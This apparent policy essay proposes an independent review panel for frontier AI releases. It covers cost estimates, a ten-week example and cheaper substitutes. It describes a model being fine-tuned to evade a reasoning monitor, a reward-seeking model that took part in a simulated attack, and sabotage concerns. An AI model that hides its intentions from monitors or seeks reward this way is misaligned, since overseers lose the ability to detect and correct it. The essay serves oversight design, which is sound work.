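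The panel also needs to see the doubts that reviewers later dropped. Shanlai Lu's dissent on NuScale is on record because the NRC has a procedure for recording dissent. At Anthropic, a survey of 16 employees was the main basis for concluding that Opus 4.6 could not soon replace an entry-level researcher. In the final count, none of the 16 said it could. But METR points out that five of them had first answered that this was likely within three months or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. They may have misunderstood the question, or the follow-up may have put pressure on them. METR could raise the point because Anthropic disclosed the original answers, and a panel that saw only the final count would have had no reason to ask about them.

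The government team should therefore keep a log of every test it requested, how the developer replied, and why the team dropped any request. Reviewers should also be free to speak to the panel without a manager present. OpenAI's program for embedded assessors, announced in November 2026, is more restrictive. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts assessors from Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

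### Publication and a reply before release

The developer should not have a veto over publication, as the Fermi dispute shows. The applicant in that dispute had the committee's letter months before the public did. In 2026 Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report. It used its editorial control only to have METR rephrase one minor point, and METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

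A workable rule would give the developer five days to propose cuts and leave the decision to the panel, except for classified material. METR has already tried four tests for redactions. It asked how much Anthropic had cut, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the cuts balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether any cuts affected METR's disagreements with the report. Anthropic had cut five passages, and METR concluded that publishing them would have added little to the public's understanding of the risk.

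The team should answer the panel's letter in writing before the release, and the developer should answer any recommendation about its safeguards. In the NuScale review, the committee recorded its disagreement with the staff's reply in November 2020, two months after the NRC approved the design. When the MAX returned to service, four of its board's tasks were still open. The FDA approved aducanumab on a ground its advisers had never considered, which suggests that the panel should also be able to comment if the reply relies on a new argument. It should have two working days to do so.

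Neither the American nor the British team can delay a release, so this duty to respond would at first be a term of the access agreement. A developer could break the agreement and release the model anyway. The panel could then only publish its letter with a note that it had received no response.

### Ten weeks before a release

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on June 1, 2027. On March 23, it agrees on an evaluation plan with the government team. The plan includes testing whether the model can carry out a harmful task while hiding its intentions from a monitor that reads its reasoning. The team had asked to fine-tune the model (train it further) to hide its intentions as well as possible. The developer replied that it had no engineers to spare, so the team settled for instructing the model to hide them. In 2026, METR criticized Anthropic's evidence on this subject for a similar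 gap.

**The plan, March 23 to April 2.** The dropped request triggers a referral. Before opening the plan, each panel member writes down how the model might cause serious harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) recommends this order so that reviewers don't just adopt the developer's view of the risks. It should also make the two tiers less likely to miss the same risks. The members then read the plan and the log and choose three questions to pursue. On April 2 they recommend fine-tuning the model for one task and setting the pass mark before anyone sees results. The developer assigns two engineers for three days.

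**The draft findings, May 11 to 18.** After five weeks of testing, the team reports that the fine-tuned model evades the monitor more often than the original, but less often than the pass mark allows. One reviewer thinks the pass mark is too lenient. The panel's staff repeat the test on a small scale and read 200 transcripts for signs that the model had detected the test. Panel members interview the dissenting reviewer and meet for two days. In their letter of May 18, they accept the finding for the model as tested, but say it would not hold if the developer gave the model more tools. They also recommend that the developer monitor all of the model's internal use instead of a sample.

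**The last two weeks.** The team and the developer reply by May 25. The panel's staff compare the release version with the one the team tested, looking for changes to safeguards, tools and instructions. The panel publishes a final note on Friday, May 28, and the model goes on sale after the holiday weekend.

The panel could not review most of the team's work. It would read only summaries of the biology and hacking results that its three questions didn't cover. It could not examine the training data, the security of the model's weights or the effects on ordinary users. The developer's engineers would probably have been using the model before March 23, so the panel could not prevent harm from that use. If a new problem appeared on May 26, the panel could describe it but would have no time to investigate.

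### The cost in expert days

The estimate below assumes that four members lead the review and the other eight read the main documents and attend the meeting. The technical staff do the testing.

| Stage | Four lead members | Eight other members | Technical staff | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 12 | 8 | 6 | 26 |
| Testing | 4 | 0 | 20 | 24 |
| Draft findings | 20 | 24 | 15 | 59 |
| Last two weeks | 12 | 8 | 9 | 29 |
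| Total | 48 | 40 | 50 | 138 |

The only close comparison is the review by Barrett and colleagues. Six people each spent about a day a week for three months on a published Google DeepMind safety case, nearly 80 days in all. They produced one round of comments on one argument, with little help from the developer. The panel's members would spend 88 days on three questions over three rounds, so the estimate is more likely too low than too high.

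If members work 100 days a year, as on the ACRS, a panel of twelve has 1,200 days a year. Setting aside a fifth for self-initiated reviews and administration leaves enough for about ten models. If each review took 50% longer, the panel could review seven. Five developers releasing four major models a year each would produce twenty, so the triggers would have to exclude at least half of them. The panel also could not take on a second model in the week of the draft findings, when members would use 44 of their combined 60 working days.

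At an assumed $2,000 a day, including travel and overheads, one review would cost about $280,000. Ten would cost $2.8 million, more than a quarter of the American center's annual budget.

### Speed

Recent outside reviews support the complaint that releases come too fast for a second tier. METR received a draft of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report on February 11, 2026, and submitted its final review to Anthropic for clearance on March 4. Three weeks is quick, but the model was already on sale. METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model had not been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In May, METR (2026) published its review of a section on automated research in another Anthropic report, from February. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for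 evaluating them.

The best reply is for the panel to start by reviewing the plan, because members can notice a missing test without seeing results. In the example, the panel works alongside the team and adds no time unless a document arrives late. For reactors, Emche and colleagues proposed a firm deadline for the staff's documents, with the committee's meeting postponed if the staff miss it. For AI, a postponed meeting might fall after the release, so the panel should instead publish on the agreed date and list what it did not receive.

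This reply is weaker if the near-final model arrives late. Apollo had less than two weeks with early versions of Opus 4.6. The panel could use AI to read transcripts faster, but Stein warns in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* that experts who work with accurate automated systems check less for themselves and consider fewer explanations. Members would therefore need to judge a sample of transcripts before seeing the AI's assessment.

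### Ties to developers

People who understand frontier models have often worked for a developer or may soon join one. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) advises California on implementing its frontier AI law. By the time the Carnegie Endowment published it, one of its 18 writers and advisers had moved to Anthropic and another to OpenAI. Brundage led policy research at OpenAI before founding AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits. AVERI's first $7.5 million included money from AI company employees, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Brundage sees these donors as insiders who want more accountability. That may well be true, but a reader can't easily check their motives.

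The FDA voting studies found bias mainly among members tied only to the applicant, which suggests that the panel need not exclude everyone with a tie. It could bar current employees and shareholders of any frontier developer, require former employees to wait two years before joining, and exclude members from cases involving their former employers. A panel of twelve could exclude three members from a case and still have nine to review it.

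The panel also doesn't need twelve specialists in frontier models. Some of the six people on Barrett's team had never worked on safety cases before, but the team still found that DeepMind's argument did not define "severe harm". It also questioned the claim that a model would need exceptional stealth to cause such harm. In 2012 a faulty software update at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of orders within 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million, without anyone concealing anything. An engineer from aviation or finance might think of that example sooner than an AI researcher would.

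### Secrecy

Developers will want to protect their training methods, and governments will want to protect the details of biological and hacking tests. METR's experience with Anthropic suggests that a review can protect commercial secrets without leaving much out. Classified tests, such as the National Security Agency's hacking tests, are harder to review because only members with security clearances could judge them.

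The ACRS can leave classified material out of its public reports. An AI panel could do the same by putting sensitive recommendations in a secret annex, while publishing how many there were, how members voted, and whether the team accepted each one. Readers would learn that the tiers disagreed, but not why. Not knowing the reasons would be a serious loss for a model whose main danger is hacking, and nothing in the design fully makes up for it.

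### Changes after release

A developer can change a model's safeguards overnight, whereas a reactor takes years to modify. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding expire when any of those assumptions no longer holds. The panel could do the same in its letters. In the ten-week example, the finding about hidden reasoning would expire if the model were given more tools, and the question would go back to the team.

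The conditions need to be chosen carefully, because some may be outside the developer's control. Anthropic listed the claims that would have to remain true for its Opus 4.6 assessment to cover later models. METR wanted to add that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale, since another company might have weaker safeguards against sabotage. Anthropic could hardly guarantee this, because it depends on its customers. The developer would also have to report most changes itself, so the panel would need to make occasional unannounced checks, which Charnock and colleagues describe as standard practice in nuclear safeguards and food inspection.

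The ACRS handles unfinished questions similarly, as when it listed eight areas for Kemmerer's operating license. But Kemmerer can't run without that second license. A model already on sale needs no such license, so whether a condition on its use can be enforced depends on the agreement that sets it.

### False comfort

A weak panel could do harm if developers cited its letters as proof of safety, or if the government team took less care because someone else would check. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether even Anthropic's plan to admit independent evaluators will produce meaningful oversight. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the evaluators' independence and the science they rely on. If the science is poor, both tiers will miss the same problems.

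The panel can limit the damage by listing in every letter what it did not examine. It should also refuse to give an opinion when it lacks the team's log, the dissents or a usable version of the model, because a refusal is harder to advertise than a cautious endorsement. Apollo declined to give an opinion on Opus 4.6 because it could not learn enough about the model.

Testing the panel would be a better protection. Charnock and colleagues describe Hacker-Opus, an Anthropic model that strongly tends to seek reward. Anthropic's automated evaluations did not detect severe misalignment in it, although it readily took part in a simulated attack on another company. A developer could give the team and the panel a model with a known fault of this kind without telling them about the fault. After enough trials, outsiders could estimate how often each tier misses a fault and how often both miss the same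 one. No nuclear, drug or aviation panel has such estimates. If the panel found almost nothing that the team had missed, the government should close the panel.

Buhl and colleagues suggest that new review bodies begin by giving advice and take on decision-making powers later. A two-year trial would fit that suggestion and leave time for a few tests with planted faults.

### Cheaper substitutes

**A rival review team** would argue that the model is unsafe. Barrett and colleagues similarly wrote three counterarguments to DeepMind's safety case. At about 80 expert days, a rival team would cost less than the panel, and it should share fewer blind spots with the developer because it starts from the opposite conclusion. But a team whose job is to object will also object to good evidence, so somebody has to judge between the two sides. In 2025 Anthropic published its pilot sabotage report with separate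 reviews by METR and an internal team. Anthropic did not accept every criticism and left some disagreements unresolved, so readers could see the arguments but had no neutral verdict. A rival team that challenges only the developer's case would also miss concessions by government reviewers, unless it could see their log.

**A foreign institute** could serve as the second tier with few new staff. Britain's AI Security Institute and the American center could read each other's draft findings. EASA's record on the MAX is mixed. It largely relied on the FAA before the crashes but improved on the FAA's review after them. The British and American institutes both depend on developers' goodwill for access, so both could go easy on the same company. They would also have trouble sharing classified results.

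**A protected dissent channel** would cost the least. A reviewer who disagreed could file a written objection, the agency would have to answer it, and no manager could punish the author. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies for related protections, including shielding evaluators from retaliatory lawsuits and letting them publish where their conclusions differ. The channel would work well against accommodation, because staff who give way usually know what they gave up. It would not help with errors that nobody noticed, such as the FAA engineers' ignorance of MCAS's full power. Someone independent would also have to read the objections. The formal dispute over eteplirsen went to the FDA's commissioner, who let the approval stand, and Lu's supervisor answered the dissent on NuScale.

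**Random re-examination of past reviews** would use Brundage and colleagues' method of having a second auditor repeat the work. It could not stop a release, but it would avoid most of the objection about speed, and it could encourage care in every review. If each repeat took 80 days, four a year would take 320 days, compared with about 1,400 for ten full panel reviews. The developer would have to keep the tested version of the model, and the team would have to keep its log. Unlike the other substitutes, a random sample would show roughly how often reviews go wrong, although getting a reliable rate from four cases a year would take a long time.

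A government that could not afford a panel would do best to combine the last two options. Dissenters would identify concessions while there was still time to correct them, and the random repeats would sometimes find errors that no reviewer had noticed. The full panel adds the most when the team has dropped a test and nobody has objected, because it can ask for the test before the release, as the members did on April 2 in the example.
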